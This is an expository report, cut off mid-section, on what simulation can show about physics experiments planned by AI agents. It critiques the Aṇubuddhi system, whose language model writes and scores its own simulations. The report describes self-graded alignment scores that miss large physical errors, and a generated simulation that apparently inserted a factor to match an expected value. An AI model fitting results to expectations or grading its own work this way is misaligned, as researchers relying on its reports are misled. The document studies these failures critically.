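# What simulation can and cannot show about laboratory experiments planned by AI agents

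## What an experiment plan has to get right, and what a simulation can check

An AI agent is an AI model that works in steps and calls on tools such as code, simulators or laboratory instruments. Researchers now ask agents to plan physical experiments. An experiment plan specifies the parts, their positions, the settings and the expected detector readings. The equipment has not been built yet, and building it is slow and expensive, so researchers usually judge whether a plan would work by using a simulator, a program that computes how a described apparatus would behave under a chosen physical model.

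Experimental physicists relied on simulation long before AI agents existed. Agents now design experiments, and in some systems the same agent also writes the simulation and grades the result. How much a laboratory can learn from a simulated success depends on what the simulation included and which part of the plan it tested.

### Designing an apparatus, as opposed to running one

*GRACE* (2026), a paper on an agent for particle physics, describes the design task as proposing detector shapes, materials or changes to an apparatus, and judging which of them would extend what the experiment can measure. This is the kind of experiment design discussed here, and it is easy to confuse with other work of the same name.

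Operating an instrument is a different job from planning an experiment. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), agents worked with virtual instruments that replay, mostly by interpolation, the recorded responses of real devices. They met 70 to 83 percent of the criteria for taking a measurement but only 28 to 46 percent of those for analysing it. Other people had settled what the device was before the agents started. The same is true of the agents in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) that operate an atomic force microscope or a machine for growing thin films one atomic layer at a time.

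Statisticians use "design of experiments" to mean choosing which conditions to test and how many samples to take. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines it roughly as a series of tests in which the experimenter deliberately changes a system's inputs and measures the effect. PhyBench, a simulated laboratory in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), tests this skill. The laboratory has a robot arm and a ready-made apparatus, such as two sliders on a rail, and the agent decides which conditions to create and how to measure them.

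The agents in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) design apparatus. They write a description of bodies, masses, friction and joints, and the simulator installs the result and returns readings. The apparatus exists only in the simulator, so it needs no parts from a catalogue, its material costs nothing, and it only has to work in the program. Parts, costs and real-world performance become problems when someone intends to build the apparatus.

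### Three parts of a plan, on a Michelson interferometer

A plan for a real apparatus can be right or wrong in its component selection, geometric layout and quantitative prediction. Component selection is the choice of parts and their specifications, such as the laser's wavelength, the type of crystal and the detector. Geometric layout covers the positions, angles, distances and connections of those parts. Quantitative prediction covers the values the experimenter is expected to measure, such as count rates or efficiency.

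The Michelson interferometer is simple enough to show how a plan can get some of these right and others wrong. A laser beam meets a beam splitter, which sends half the light to one mirror and half to another. Both halves return to the splitter, recombine and fall on a detector. The light is bright where the two waves arrive in step and dark where they arrive out of step. Moving one mirror back by half a wavelength lengthens that beam's round trip by a whole wavelength, so the signal goes through one full cycle of bright and dark, called a fringe. The contrast of the fringes is the difference between the brightest and darkest signals divided by their sum, and it ranges from 0 (no fringes) to 1.

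Suppose a plan specifies a helium-neon laser with a wavelength of 632.8 nanometres, one fixed mirror, one mirror that a motorised stage can move by 100 micrometres, and a light detector 1 millimetre wide.

The plan may specify the wrong laser. Fringes form only if the two returning waves keep a steady phase relation, and light with a spread of frequencies loses that relation as the arms become unequal. According to a University of Wisconsin laboratory sheet, if the light is spread evenly over a band of frequencies, contrast falls to zero when the path difference reaches the speed of light divided by the bandwidth. For a bandwidth of 3 gigahertz that is 10 centimetres, or 5 centimetres of mirror movement, since the light travels each arm twice. In a filmed demonstration from MIT OpenCourseWare, a carefully aligned Michelson with a helium-neon laser gave good fringes with equal arms, very poor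 ones at a path difference of 10 centimetres, and none at about 45. The demonstrator concluded that the fault had to be in the light source. A companion film supports this conclusion by showing that the fringes were still good at about 30 centimetres when a polariser let through only one of the laser's frequencies.

The entry "helium-neon laser, 632.8 nm" in a parts list can be right or wrong depending on a specification it leaves out and on the layout. The multi-frequency laser would have worked if the interferometer's arms had been equal in length. Michelson used a broadband source in the Michelson–Morley experiment and had to make the arms almost exactly equal, according to RP Photonics' *Michelson Interferometers*. Some cheap lasers do work, since typical laser diodes stay coherent over more than 10 metres (Lipman, *Interferometer*, 2020).

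If the laser is good but one mirror is tilted by a milliradian, about 0.06 of a degree, the reflected beam turns by twice that angle and meets the other beam at a slight angle. The light at the detector then forms stripes about 0.32 millimetres apart. A detector 1 millimetre wide averages over three of them, which leaves about 5 percent of the contrast that straight mirrors would give. The experimenter sees almost no interference, even though every part on the list and every connection is correct.

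A plan can specify the right hardware and still predict the wrong numbers. *Anubuddhi* (Rithvik, 2025) reports a simulated Michelson interferometer with a fringe period of 316 nanometres and ten fringes over a 100-micrometre scan. The textbook relation, given in the University of Central Florida's *The Michelson Interferometer*, is Δd = mλ/2, where Δd is the distance the mirror moves, m the number of fringes that pass and λ the wavelength. At 632.8 nanometres, 100 micrometres of travel gives 316 fringes, about thirty times the number reported. An interferometer built to such a plan could work well, but someone who counted 316 fringes and trusted the plan might look for a fault in the equipment.

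### Verification and validation

Engineers who depend on simulations ask two questions when deciding whether to believe one. Verification is showing that a program correctly computes its intended model. Validation is showing, by comparison with measurements, that the model describes the real system well enough for a stated use. *Verification and Validation*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, gives the popular version of these questions, "did we solve the equations right?" and "did we solve the right equations?" NASA's official definition of validation includes the model's intended uses. This matters because a program that predicts fringe spacing very well may be useless for predicting contrast, so nobody can validate a simulator in general.

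Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, write the total error of a simulation (the simulated value minus the true value in nature) as a sum of four differences:

E = (f_sim − f_ideal) + (f_ideal − f_model) + (f_model − f_exp) + (f_exp − f_nature)

Here f_sim is the program's output, f_ideal is the output the same program would give on a computer with unlimited speed and memory, f_model is the exact solution of the model's equations, f_exp is the measured value, and f_nature is the true value. The brackets are, in order, numerical approximation error, algorithm and coding error, model error, and measurement error. Verification covers the first two, and validation covers the third.

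These errors can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose the true contrast of an interferometer is 0.80 and the measurement is perfect. The model ignores some of the laser's frequency spread and, solved exactly, gives 0.85. A programming mistake lowers the result by 0.05, so the program prints 0.80 and matches the measurement to two decimal places. Lengthening one arm would probably end the agreement, because the two errors have unrelated causes. This is one reason why NASA (2026), in the handbook to its standard, advises verifying a program before validating it: a match from an unverified program gives no reliable basis for conclusions about any case other than the one tested.

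To find coding mistakes, Roy and Oberkampf recommend running the program on a problem with a known exact solution and checking whether the output approaches that solution at the expected rate as the steps in space and time get finer. The Michelson interferometer provides a simple test of this kind, since any program for it should return one fringe per 316.4 nanometres of mirror travel. Smooth convergence alone is weak evidence, because an algorithm can converge at the proper rate to the wrong solution. Even a stable, correct solution of the equations doesn't show that they were the right equations to use.

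Validating a simulator requires measurements, and one measurement can validate it only at a single setting, which the NASA handbook calls "point validation". Agreement across many settings establishes a domain of validation, the region of inputs within which the simulator's output compares well with the evidence. The handbook's example is a program that predicts the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays when parts of the station shade them. The program uses a simplified geometry of the station, but analysts found that its output matched telemetry and video from orbit well.

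A new plan from an agent cannot have support like that, because nobody has built the apparatus and so no measurements of it exist. At best, somebody has validated the simulator on similar equipment. Roy and Oberkampf count the step from the tested cases to the untested one as an additional source of uncertainty. Its size depends on how far the new design departs from the old ones, which is a problem because people often ask an agent for a plan in order to get a novel design.

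### When a simulated pass carries over to the bench

Given a program that computes its model correctly, a plan that passes in simulation will also work when built if four conditions hold:

1. The simulation represents the plan as written.
2. Its physics includes every effect that matters to the result.
3. Its input values are true of the parts that the builder will use.
4. The builder can hold the tolerances that the plan requires.

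Together they are enough. No single one is strictly necessary, since a badly simulated plan can still work by luck.

Representation can easily fail because a simulator runs on code or an input file that a person or a model wrote from the plan. If the plan has arms of 30 and 75 centimetres and the code makes both 30, the output describes a different interferometer that is more tolerant of imperfections. To catch ordinary slips, the NASA handbook suggests having the program log all its inputs so that the user can compare them with the intended values. This works when the plan states every value the program needs. If the plan omits one, whoever writes the code has to choose it, and the log will list it like any other input.

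Missing physics is harder to spot because an effect left out of the model leaves no trace in the output. A simulation that treats the laser as a single pure frequency will show perfect fringes at any arm length, so it would not have revealed the problem with the MIT arrangement at 45 centimetres. In a Michelson at UC Santa Barbara with one mirror about 25.5 metres away, the two returning beams differed so much in intensity that the experimenters needed a filter in the shorter path to see the fringes. A simulation with two equal beams would show fringes without the filter. The NASA handbook gives an example from aerodynamics, where treating air as a perfect gas is acceptable for many flows at subsonic and low supersonic speeds but, with the same equations and code, may break down in the heat of a spacecraft's entry into an atmosphere. The difference that remains between simulation and reality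 when all the inputs are correct is called the model discrepancy.

The inputs to a simulation may be wrong. Roy and Oberkampf note that a fair comparison with experiment requires measuring the starting conditions, boundary conditions and system properties and using them as the model's inputs. The NASA handbook ranks inputs by quality, from "notional" (an uninformed or hypothetical estimate) through informed estimates, specified requirements and derived values up to "measured". Before anyone has bought the parts, an agent has at best a manufacturer's data sheet and at worst a plausible guess. Parts also age. In the University of Wisconsin sheet, students measure the coherence length of a helium-neon laser that has been in service for more than 15 years, and no data sheet would settle that value. An imperfect input is still usable if the plan states how uncertain it is.

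Build tolerance is how far parts and positions may deviate from the plan before the experiment stops working. With the 1-millimetre detector, a mirror tilt of 0.1 milliradians keeps about 84 percent of the contrast, while a tilt of 1 milliradian keeps 5 percent. A simulation that assumes perfectly aligned mirrors shows the same strong signal in both cases. Running it many times with slightly different inputs shows whether the result holds. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks drawn largely from optics, tests some designs at up to 12 "fabrication corners", which are combinations of the deviations that manufacturing may introduce. On an optical table, the experimenter can adjust parts instead of placing them precisely, as the MIT demonstrator did by readjusting a mirror after changing the path length. A plan with adjustable mounts and an alignment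 procedure is therefore much easier to build than one that relies on placing each mirror correctly the first time, though few simulations would show the difference.

Some claims depend on more of these conditions than others. A fringe count needs only the wavelength and the mirror travel, so a very crude simulation can get it right. Contrast depends on the laser's spectrum, the arm lengths, the mirror angles, the balance of the beams and the width of the detector, and an error in any of these spoils it. Passing a check therefore means little until one knows what was checked. The strongest system that Momeni and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra, produced valid designs on all 16 of the benchmark's open-ended tasks, meaning that the designs satisfied the rules on matters such as geometry, connections and operating limits. Only two of the 16 came within 5 percent of all their performance targets.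 Both figures come from simulation and rule checks, so they don't show how the devices would behave once fabricated.

### What a pass is worth

As an invented example, suppose an agent produces 1,000 plans, of which 200 would work if built and 800 would not. A feasibility check (any test, short of building, of whether a plan would work) passes 95 percent of the plans that would work and 30 percent of the rest. It therefore passes 190 plans that would work and 240 that would fail, which are called false passes. Of the 430 plans that pass, 190, or 44 percent, would work.

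In this example, the check recognises 95 percent of good plans, but fewer than half of the plans it approves would work. Its approval is still useful, because a plan picked blindly would work only 20 percent of the time. Its rejections are much more reliable, since only 10 of the 570 plans it rejects would have worked.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Share of passed plans that work |
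| --- | --- |
| As above | 44% |
| The check passes every working plan | 45% |
| The check passes 5% of bad plans instead of 30% | 83% |
| Only 5% of plans would work | 14% |
| Plans must pass two such checks with independent errors | 71% |

Rejecting more of the bad plans nearly doubles the value of a pass, while approving more of the good ones barely raises it. The figure for two checks assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. Two simulations that leave out the same effect will tend to approve the same bad plans, so the second adds little.

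If the agent draws a fresh plan each time the check rejects one, up to five attempts, it will end with an approved plan 94 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a single attempt. Still, only 44 percent of the approved plans will work. A high approval rate after many attempts can therefore reflect persistence alone. If the agent instead revises its plan in response to the simulator's feedback, the revisions may repair real faults, or they may steer the design towards whatever the simulator gets wrong.

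We would most like to know what share of the bad plans written by real agents passes real checks. Simulation alone cannot provide this number, because someone has to find out which of the approved plans fail.

### The checks in use

Researchers' checks differ mainly in where the physics comes from. In some systems, the agent that designed the experiment also writes the simulation, and a language model rates how well the code matches the design. Researchers can check designs approved this way again, using known physics. Rule checks test only the layout, such as whether a beam leaving one mirror can reach the next part. Benchmarks such as PHYSDESIGNBENCH use an expert-written evaluator that the agent cannot inspect or modify, while other tests involve a simulator that is wrong or incomplete. Virtual laboratories let an agent run experiments in software, and *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) takes its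 readings from records of real experiments. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) uses no simulation and instead compares the model's design with the one in the original paper, which the model does not see. The most direct check short of building every plan is to compare simulated results with readings from real equipment. This works for designs from earlier search programs, such as MELVIN and PyTheus, as well as for those from today's agents.

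## Simulations written and scored by the system that designed the experiment

The Michelson interferometer with ten fringes instead of 316 came from Aṇubuddhi, a system for designing quantum optics experiments. Rithvik described the system in December 2025. The user types one line, such as "Design a Bell state generator", and a language model produces a list of parts and specifications, a drawing of the optical table and an explanation of the physics. The system then writes a program to simulate the experiment, and a language model scores the program out of 10. Rithvik tested the system on 13 well-known experiments, all in simulation.

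### From one line to a parts list

Aṇubuddhi draws on three collections of parts. The first is a fixed set of more than 50 basic components, such as lasers, mirrors, beam splitters, crystals and detectors. The second holds special equipment that the language model defined when an experiment needed it, such as a cell of rubidium vapour. The third holds whole assemblies that users have approved, such as a source of photon pairs with its laser, crystal, filters and detectors.

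The system turns each request into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, finds the five stored assemblies with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the model's prompt as examples. If one matches the request by more than 80 percent, the user can use it unchanged, have the model adapt it, or ask for a new design.

Rithvik compares Aṇubuddhi's library to a research group's notebooks and calls the approved assemblies "validated". A notebook normally records what worked in the lab, but an assembly enters the library when the drawing looks right to the user, the simulation shows the expected physics, and the user confirms that the setup meets the goal. No measurement is required, so a mistake that passes these checks can be repeated in later designs that use the assembly as a precedent.

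### Two simulation modes and six stages

In the constrained mode, the simulation uses ready-made functions from two quantum optics libraries, Strawberry Fields and QuTiP. These functions rule out some kinds of nonsense, such as applying a beam splitter to an atom. But they describe light only by the number of photons in each path, which leaves out the arrival times that several of the 13 experiments depend on.

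In the free-form mode, the language model writes the simulation from scratch with general numerical libraries and chooses its own mathematics. It can cover far more experiments this way, and it can also go wrong in far more ways. Rithvik therefore puts free-form code through six stages:

1. A language model assigns the experiment to one of four kinds of physics (discrete photons, the timing of light pulses, continuous properties of light waves, or atoms), which guides the choice of mathematics.
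2. The model writes the code. Its prompt runs to 4,800 characters and lists common mistakes and realistic ranges, such as a detector efficiency between 0.1 and 0.95.
3. Before the code runs, a language model reviews it for suitable mathematics, missing parts, unrealistic parameters and unsound calculations. This review stopped about 30 percent of the code as first written.
4. The code runs in isolation, for at most 30 seconds.
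5. A language model reads the design, the code and the output, and gives an alignment score from 0 to 10.
6. If the score is below 6, or the code crashes, the model repairs the faults found and leaves the rest alone. The process allows up to three rounds, and if a repair lowers the score the system goes back to the best earlier version.

### What the alignment score measures

The language model that gives the alignment score applies four criteria. The code should model the exact physics intended. It should include all the key parts, and they should function as designed. Its parameters should match the design. It should also calculate what the design is meant to measure, so code for a design meant to measure entanglement has to do more than count photons.

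Code can run without errors and still simulate the wrong experiment, such as ordinary interference at a beam splitter when the design called for a two-photon effect. Routine debugging would not find this mistake.

The score therefore measures how well the code matches the design, both written by the same system. None of the four criteria assesses whether the experiment works. A simulation could score 10 by faithfully representing an experiment that fails or a design with the wrong crystal in it. The repair stage has the same limitation, because the system responds to a low score by rewriting the code, never the design. Of the conditions for a simulated pass to carry over to the laboratory, the score mainly addresses whether the simulation represents the plan as written.

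The review before the run covers whether parameters are realistic, but only the inputs are available then. The scoring model receives the results, but its criteria test only whether they are the right kind of quantity. An impossible result computed from sensible-looking inputs can pass both checks, and several did.

### The 13 experiments

Rithvik ran every experiment in both free-form and constrained modes and reported whichever result was better. Free-form results have an alignment score. Constrained results have a "quality rating" out of 10, except for one that has no rating, and the paper gives no criteria for these ratings.

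| Experiment | Mode and score | What came out right | Errors the paper admits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hong-Ou-Mandel interference (two photons meet at a beam splitter) | Free-form, 9 | A dip in coincidences, with a width that fits the filters | Visibility 0.75, expected 0.93; no calculation of how well the beams overlap |
| Michelson interferometer | Free-form, 8 | Fringe period 316.33 nm, theory 316.40 nm | One visibility calculation gives 0.0192, theory about 0.99; bright and dark swapped |
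| Bell state source (pairs with entangled polarisation) | Constrained, 7 | Correct entangled state and correlations | Code starts from perfect entanglement and leaves out the crystal's part in producing it |
| Mach-Zehnder interferometer (two paths, two outputs) | Free-form, 9 | One output brightens as the other dims | One output goes fully dark despite lossy mirrors; wrong formula in the energy check |
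| Delayed-choice quantum eraser | Free-form, 9 | Visibility 0.97 and 0.98 after erasure | Visibility 0.33 and 0.26 with the path known, theory about 0 |
| BB84 (encryption keys sent as polarised photons) | Free-form, 9 | An eavesdropper causes 24.51% errors, theory about 25% | Ideal photon source; no polarisation drift in the fibre |
| Franson interferometer (pairs entangled in time) | Free-form, 9 | Interference in pairs and none in single photons | Faulty correlations in the Bell test; integration time of about 0 seconds |
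| GHZ state source (three entangled photons) | Free-form, 8 | Correct target state | 1.37 × 10^11 triple coincidences a second, realistic 1 to 1,000; failed test of entanglement |
| Quantum teleportation | Free-form, 9 | Output state matches input at all five angles tried | An ideal measurement stands in for the interference at the beam splitter |
| Hyperentangled source (pairs entangled in polarisation and wavefront twist) | Free-form, 9 | Correct state, four equally likely outcomes | Pair rate 10^4 to 10^5 times too high; 2.7 billion counts a second in each detector |
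| Boson sampling (four photons in a network of beam splitters) | Constrained, none | Output probabilities agree with theory | No arrival times; losses added only afterwards |
| Electromagnetically induced transparency (one laser makes a gas transparent to another) | Constrained, 4 | Correct equations for the atoms | Rubidium density about 10^6 times too low, so no effect appears |
| Frequency converter (infrared photons to visible) | Constrained, 4 | Output wavelength 600.4 nm | Crystal period and temperature never enter the calculation |

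The alignment score hardly separates good simulations from bad ones. The BB84 simulation, whose flaws are mostly omissions, scored 9. The simulation of the hyperentangled source also scored 9, despite a pair rate that Rithvik calls unphysical.

The simulated pair rate is inconsistent with the perfect correlations that the same simulation predicts. The simulation has the crystals producing 6.11 × 10^10 photon pairs a second, and the design's counter treats photons as partners if they arrive within 500 picoseconds of each other. About 30 pairs would arrive in each such interval, so the counter could not tell which photons belonged together, and the correlations would be lost. At a realistic 10^6 pairs a second, the problem disappears.

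The GHZ source has a similar contradiction. Its code assumes that one pump photon in 10^7 splits into a pair, so each of the two 150-milliwatt lasers would yield about 3 × 10^10 pairs a second. Every triple coincidence needs a pair from each crystal. The simulated rate of triples is more than four times what the simulated pairs could supply.

In the quantum eraser, one photon of each pair passes through a double slit while its twin goes to one of four detectors. Two of the detectors reveal which slit the first photon used, and the other two erase that information. Theory predicts interference fringes only when the information is erased, and *A Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser*, which reported the original experiment, found no interference among photons whose twins had revealed the path. Aṇubuddhi's simulation gave those photons a fringe visibility of 0.26 to 0.33. Rithvik calls this a critical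 physics error in how the code treats the two slits. Some of it may be noise, since only about 1,100 photons fell into each of these groups, and a visibility calculated from the highest and lowest points of a noisy histogram is always above zero. The values are not a usable prediction of the experiment's result, whether they come from the error, noise or both.

The two experiments rated 4 fail more completely. Electromagnetically induced transparency needs a gas that starts out opaque. The code calculated a density of 16,030 rubidium atoms per cubic centimetre at 50 °C, but the paper gives the correct value as about 10^11. A gas this thin lets through 99.97 percent of the light with or without the second laser, so the simulation shows no transparency effect. The calculated density is too low by a factor of about six million, which Rithvik rounds to 10^6 in one place and 10^7 in another.

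For the frequency converter, the plan specifies a crystal with a 19.2-micrometre period, held at 95 °C. Those settings determine whether the light waves stay in step through the crystal, and so whether the device converts many photons or almost none. The code ignores both settings and uses a coupling constant of 0.3, which isn't derived from anything in the design, to get 5.9 percent conversion. In the equation Rithvik prints, conversion rises and falls repeatedly as this constant grows, and a constant about half as large would give nearly complete conversion. Rithvik acknowledges that the simulation gives "zero evidence" for or against the claimed 30 to 60 percent.

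### Two results checked by hand

Rithvik's paper contains neither of the calculations that follow, though both start from its figures.

The Michelson interferometer's simulated fringe period is 316.33 nanometres, so its ten fringes would take only 3.2 micrometres of mirror travel, but the design uses 100 micrometres. The paper lists the ten fringes among its key results without mentioning the mismatch. The code may have sampled the scan at too few points, which can make rapid fringes look like slow ones.

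In the Hong-Ou-Mandel effect, two identical photons that reach a 50:50 beam splitter at the same moment always leave on the same side, so detectors on its two sides never fire at once. If one photon arrives late, both detectors sometimes fire together. A plot of these coincidences against delay has a dip at zero delay. In the simulation, the count falls from a maximum of 20,761 to a minimum of 2,983. Rithvik reports a visibility of 0.75, says 0.93 was expected, and attributes the gap mainly to counting noise.

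Counting noise is roughly the square root of the count, or about 55 at the bottom of this dip. A visibility of 0.93 would have put the minimum near 1,450. The simulated minimum is about 1,500 counts higher, a difference of 28 times the noise. Accidental coincidences cannot explain the difference either, because the paper reports 4,910 true coincidences for every accidental one, which would mean only about four accidentals. Rithvik suggests a longer measurement, but that would raise the maximum and the minimum together and leave the visibility about the same. Something else in the code must be lowering the visibility.

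Part of the gap between the reported visibility of 0.75 and the expected 0.93 comes from using different definitions. Sadana, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in a paper on the Hong-Ou-Mandel dip, divide the drop in coincidences by the maximum, which gives 0.86 for the simulated counts. The reported 0.75 comes from dividing the drop by the sum of the maximum and minimum, as people do for ordinary fringes. The expected 0.93 uses the dip definition, as does the limit of 0.5 that Rithvik cites for classical light. Under the fringe definition, that limit would be 0.33. The simulated dip is deeper than the classical limit under either definition, so the qualitative claim holds, but the paper reporting the simulation compares 0.75 with two numbers that use the dip definition.

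Sadana and colleagues also dispute that the 50 percent limit separates quantum from classical light. They produced a dip of 99.6 percent with classical microwave pulses whose relative phase they controlled, so a dip deeper than 50 percent doesn't "unambiguously" demonstrate quantum interference, as Rithvik claims it does. They also built a photon version from parts much like those on Aṇubuddhi's list, with a 405-nanometre pump laser, the same type of crystal and a 3.1-nanometre filter, and measured a dip of 96 percent. The component selection therefore appears sound, and the low visibility appears to be a fault in the simulation.

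### Mistakes in the list of mistakes

Rithvik's openness about errors is the most useful thing in the paper, since most of the possible criticisms of the simulations come from its own "Limitations" paragraphs. Some of those paragraphs are wrong, though, and changing the code to follow them would make it worse.

The GHZ source failed its entanglement test in simulation. The Mermin inequality combines four correlations between three photons into one number, which is at most 2 under any classical explanation and 4 for an ideal GHZ state. The simulation gave 0.855, where Rithvik expected about 3.4. The paper attributes the low result to three correlations that came out as zero, each with one photon measured as horizontal or vertical and two along the diagonals. It gives ±0.707 as the right value, but zero is correct for this state. The test calls for diagonal and circular polarisation, and the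 code used horizontal and vertical in place of circular. This makes three of the four terms zero, which would explain why the total equals 0.855, the visibility that the paper reports for the diagonal measurement.

The Franson interferometer has a Bell test, another check for correlations too strong for a classical explanation. Three of its four correlations came out at −0.884. Their magnitude is too large, because correlations of this kind cannot be stronger than the visibility of the interference behind them, which was 0.706 in the simulation. Rithvik calls identical values physically impossible, but the standard settings for this test make three of the four correlations equal.

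Neither of these affects the paper's broader point that an expert needs to review the numbers, but they suggest that the review has to be independent of the paper's own diagnoses. The paper's lists also concern the simulations far more than the designs, and they miss some faults in the designs.

### How the paper counts its results

The abstract reports alignment scores of 8 to 9. That range covers only the nine free-form results, seven of which scored 9 and two 8. Of the constrained results, one scored 7, two scored 4 and one was not rated. The discussion also describes the transparency experiment as highly aligned, although it scored 4.

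The paper reports the better of two modes, which also raises the scores above what someone using Aṇubuddhi in one mode should expect. It gives no scores for the other mode, so readers can't tell how large the effect is. It also doesn't report how much the score varies when the same request goes through the system again. The published folder for the frequency converter has "Corrected" in its name, which suggests that at least this design went through more than one version.

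The paper also claims that free-form simulation did better in 11 of the 13 experiments. If Rithvik reports the better mode each time, 11 results should be free-form, but the paper shows nine. Either the count is wrong or two experiments appear in their worse mode. The methods section also describes the constrained mode as unable to model atomic physics, yet the rubidium experiment appears in that mode. The paper uses the 11 of 13 count to argue that future systems should prefer flexible code over a fixed framework. That may well be good advice, but the count is weak support for it.

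### Trusting the structure more than the numbers

Rithvik concludes that a high alignment score reliably indicates a correct structure (the right parts, physics and observables), but that experts need to review the numbers before anyone builds the experiment. The second claim is well supported. Simulations of textbook experiments contained errors by factors of thousands or millions, and some of these simulations had scores of 9.

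The score can show that the code has the same structure as the design, but someone who knows the experiment has to judge whether that structure is right. For these 13 designs, the evidence is Rithvik's own assessment. The paper says that high alignment for the hyperentangled source "confirms the optical architecture would function as intended" in a laboratory, but comparing a design with its own simulation cannot confirm that. Physicists have repeatedly published descriptions of most of these experiments, so a language model may well have learned the parts lists from its training data. Correct parts lists are useful to a student, but they are weaker evidence that the model would get an unpublished design right.

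Rithvik attributes the wrong numbers to language models' weakness in numerical reasoning. The software supports GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, among others. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, but the score would still measure the same thing.

Rithvik proposes checking computed values against physical databases. After the code runs, the system would compare the results with atomic data, typical crystal efficiencies and detector specifications, and send any mismatch back to the model with the numbers attached. In the paper's example, the system would tell the model that its rubidium density at 70 °C is a thousand times below the literature value and that it should check the vapour pressure formula. One such reference source is *Alkali D Line Data*, an online collection of physical and optical data for alkali atoms, though its compiler warns that it is not a critical review.

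Such a check would have caught the 2.7 billion counts a second, which is far more than the detectors can register. It would also have caught the rubidium density, but correcting the density would not have fixed that simulation. Absorption depends on optical depth, which is proportional to density. The code calculated an optical depth of 0.00035, and Rithvik says the experiment needs 10 to 100. With 10^11 atoms per cubic centimetre, the same code would give about 2,200. A likely reason is that the code ignores the atoms' thermal motion, which spreads their absorption over a range of frequencies and weakens it at any one of them. Rithvik lists this omission, but checking inputs against a database would not correct it.

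The check also needs a reliable reference value, and the paper doesn't give a consistent one for photon pairs. Its discussion gives the efficiency of the crystal in the hyperentangled source as one pair per 10^7 pump photons, but its comments on the GHZ source, which uses the same material, describe that figure as about a thousand times too high. The Franson simulation, with a different crystal, implies one pair per 10^11. With a 300-milliwatt laser, one pair per 10^7 photons gives exactly the excessive rate in the hyperentangled source, so that rate would have passed a check against a database containing this value.

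Other errors don't contradict any database entry. Rithvik also suggests comparing results with exact solutions, where they exist, and with published experiments, which would catch the errors in the quantum eraser simulation and probably those in the Hong-Ou-Mandel dip. A simpler test would work for the frequency converter. Changing the crystal's temperature and rerunning the code should change the answer, but it would stay at 5.9 percent.

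## Approved designs checked again against known physics

Rithvik claims that a high alignment score indicates the right parts and physics. One way to test this without building anything is to compare the published specifications with what physicists already know about each type of experiment.

Four of the 13 designs fail when checked against known physics, and three of those four scored 9. The analysis is this report's own and applies results from the physics literature to Rithvik's specifications. Rithvik does not draw the same conclusions. Like the simulations, the analysis does not test the designs in a laboratory. The four designs looked doubtful from the start, so they can't be used to estimate how often Aṇubuddhi makes such mistakes.

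### A Franson interferometer that counts the wrong pairs

In a Franson interferometer, a crystal emits two photons at the same unpredictable moment, and each photon takes either a short or a long path to its own detector. The photons arrive together if both take the short path or both take the long one. Nothing reveals which pair of paths they took, so the two possibilities interfere. As a result, the rate of joint detections rises and falls as the experimenter adjusts the phases.

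If one photon takes the short path and the other the long path, they arrive at different times. These pairs do not interfere, because the earlier arrival shows when the pair was emitted, as *Energy-time entanglement, Elements of Reality, and Local Realism* (2011) explains. The experimenter has to exclude them by counting only pairs whose photons arrive closer together than the delay between the paths.

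The paths in Aṇubuddhi's design differ in length by 30 millimetres, which light covers in 100 picoseconds. The counter's coincidence window is 2 nanoseconds, twenty times that delay, so it cannot exclude the early-late pairs and counts them along with the others.

A short calculation gives the effect on the fringes. With 50:50 beam splitters, a photon has an amplitude of magnitude 1/2 to reach a given detector by a given path. Each of the four combinations of paths for a pair therefore has an amplitude of magnitude 1/4 and, on its own, a probability of 1/16. The short-short and long-long amplitudes add before squaring:

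|1/4 + e^(iφ)/4|² = (2 + 2 cos φ)/16

Here φ is the sum of the phase differences in the two interferometers. The two kinds of early-late pair contribute 1/16 each, whatever the phase, so the probability of a joint detection is

P = (4 + 2 cos φ)/16

The coincidence probability varies between 6/16 and 2/16, which gives a visibility of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 50 percent. *Ultrafast quantum interferometry with energy-time entangled photons* (2018) gives the same upper limit for a Franson interferometer that does not select photons by arrival time. Without the early-late pairs, the minimum probability would be zero and the visibility could reach 100 percent.

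The design is meant to violate a Bell inequality. According to *Quantum Nonlocality in Two-Photon Experiments at Berkeley* (Chiao, Kwiat and Steinberg, 1995), this requires a fringe visibility above 70.7 percent (1/√2) and some assumptions about the photons that the detectors miss. Aṇubuddhi's interferometer would produce fringes, but their visibility would be too low.

The simulation gave a visibility of 70.59 percent, and Rithvik reports that it matches the "theoretical Franson limit" of 70.71 percent. But 70.71 percent is the threshold for a Bell violation, and theory predicts 100 percent for an ideal instrument. The simulated state is perfectly entangled and contains only early-early and late-late pairs, so the code should also have produced 100 percent. The language model that wrote the code probably inserted a factor of 1/√2 to produce the expected 70.71 percent.

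*Quantum interferometers* (2023) gives two usual conditions on the path difference, which should be longer than the coherence length of a single photon and shorter than that of the pair. Aṇubuddhi's design meets both. Rithvik also lists as validated the condition that the delay should be shorter than the coincidence window, but the delay should be longer than the window.

A path difference above 60 centimetres would solve the problem, since the delay would then exceed 2 nanoseconds. If the counter accepts photons only up to 1 nanosecond apart, 30 centimetres would be enough. The laser in Aṇubuddhi's design stays coherent for about a millisecond, so it would allow the longer paths. Chiao and colleagues used a difference of 63 centimetres and measured a Bell parameter of −2.63 ± 0.08. Its magnitude is at most 2 under any local classical explanation, and could not exceed about 1.4 with a visibility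 of 50 percent.

Faster timing could also fix the problem, though longer paths are safer. *High-Visibility Franson Interference Enabled by Passive Photonic Integrated Interferometers at Telecom Wavelengths* (2026) counts only pairs within 100 picoseconds of zero delay. With Aṇubuddhi's short paths, the limit would have to be about 50 picoseconds, which is also the timing error listed for each detector. If that figure is the full width of a bell-shaped error distribution, the visibility could still reach about 95 percent. If it is the standard deviation, the visibility would be about 70 percent, which is too low.

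### A teleportation analyser that recognises two states out of four

Quantum teleportation transfers the polarisation of one photon to another photon elsewhere. The sender, Alice, and the receiver, Bob, share an entangled pair of photons. Alice measures her photon from the pair jointly with the photon whose polarisation she wants to transfer, to find which of four entangled states, called Bell states, the two are in. Bob then uses her result to correct his photon's polarisation.

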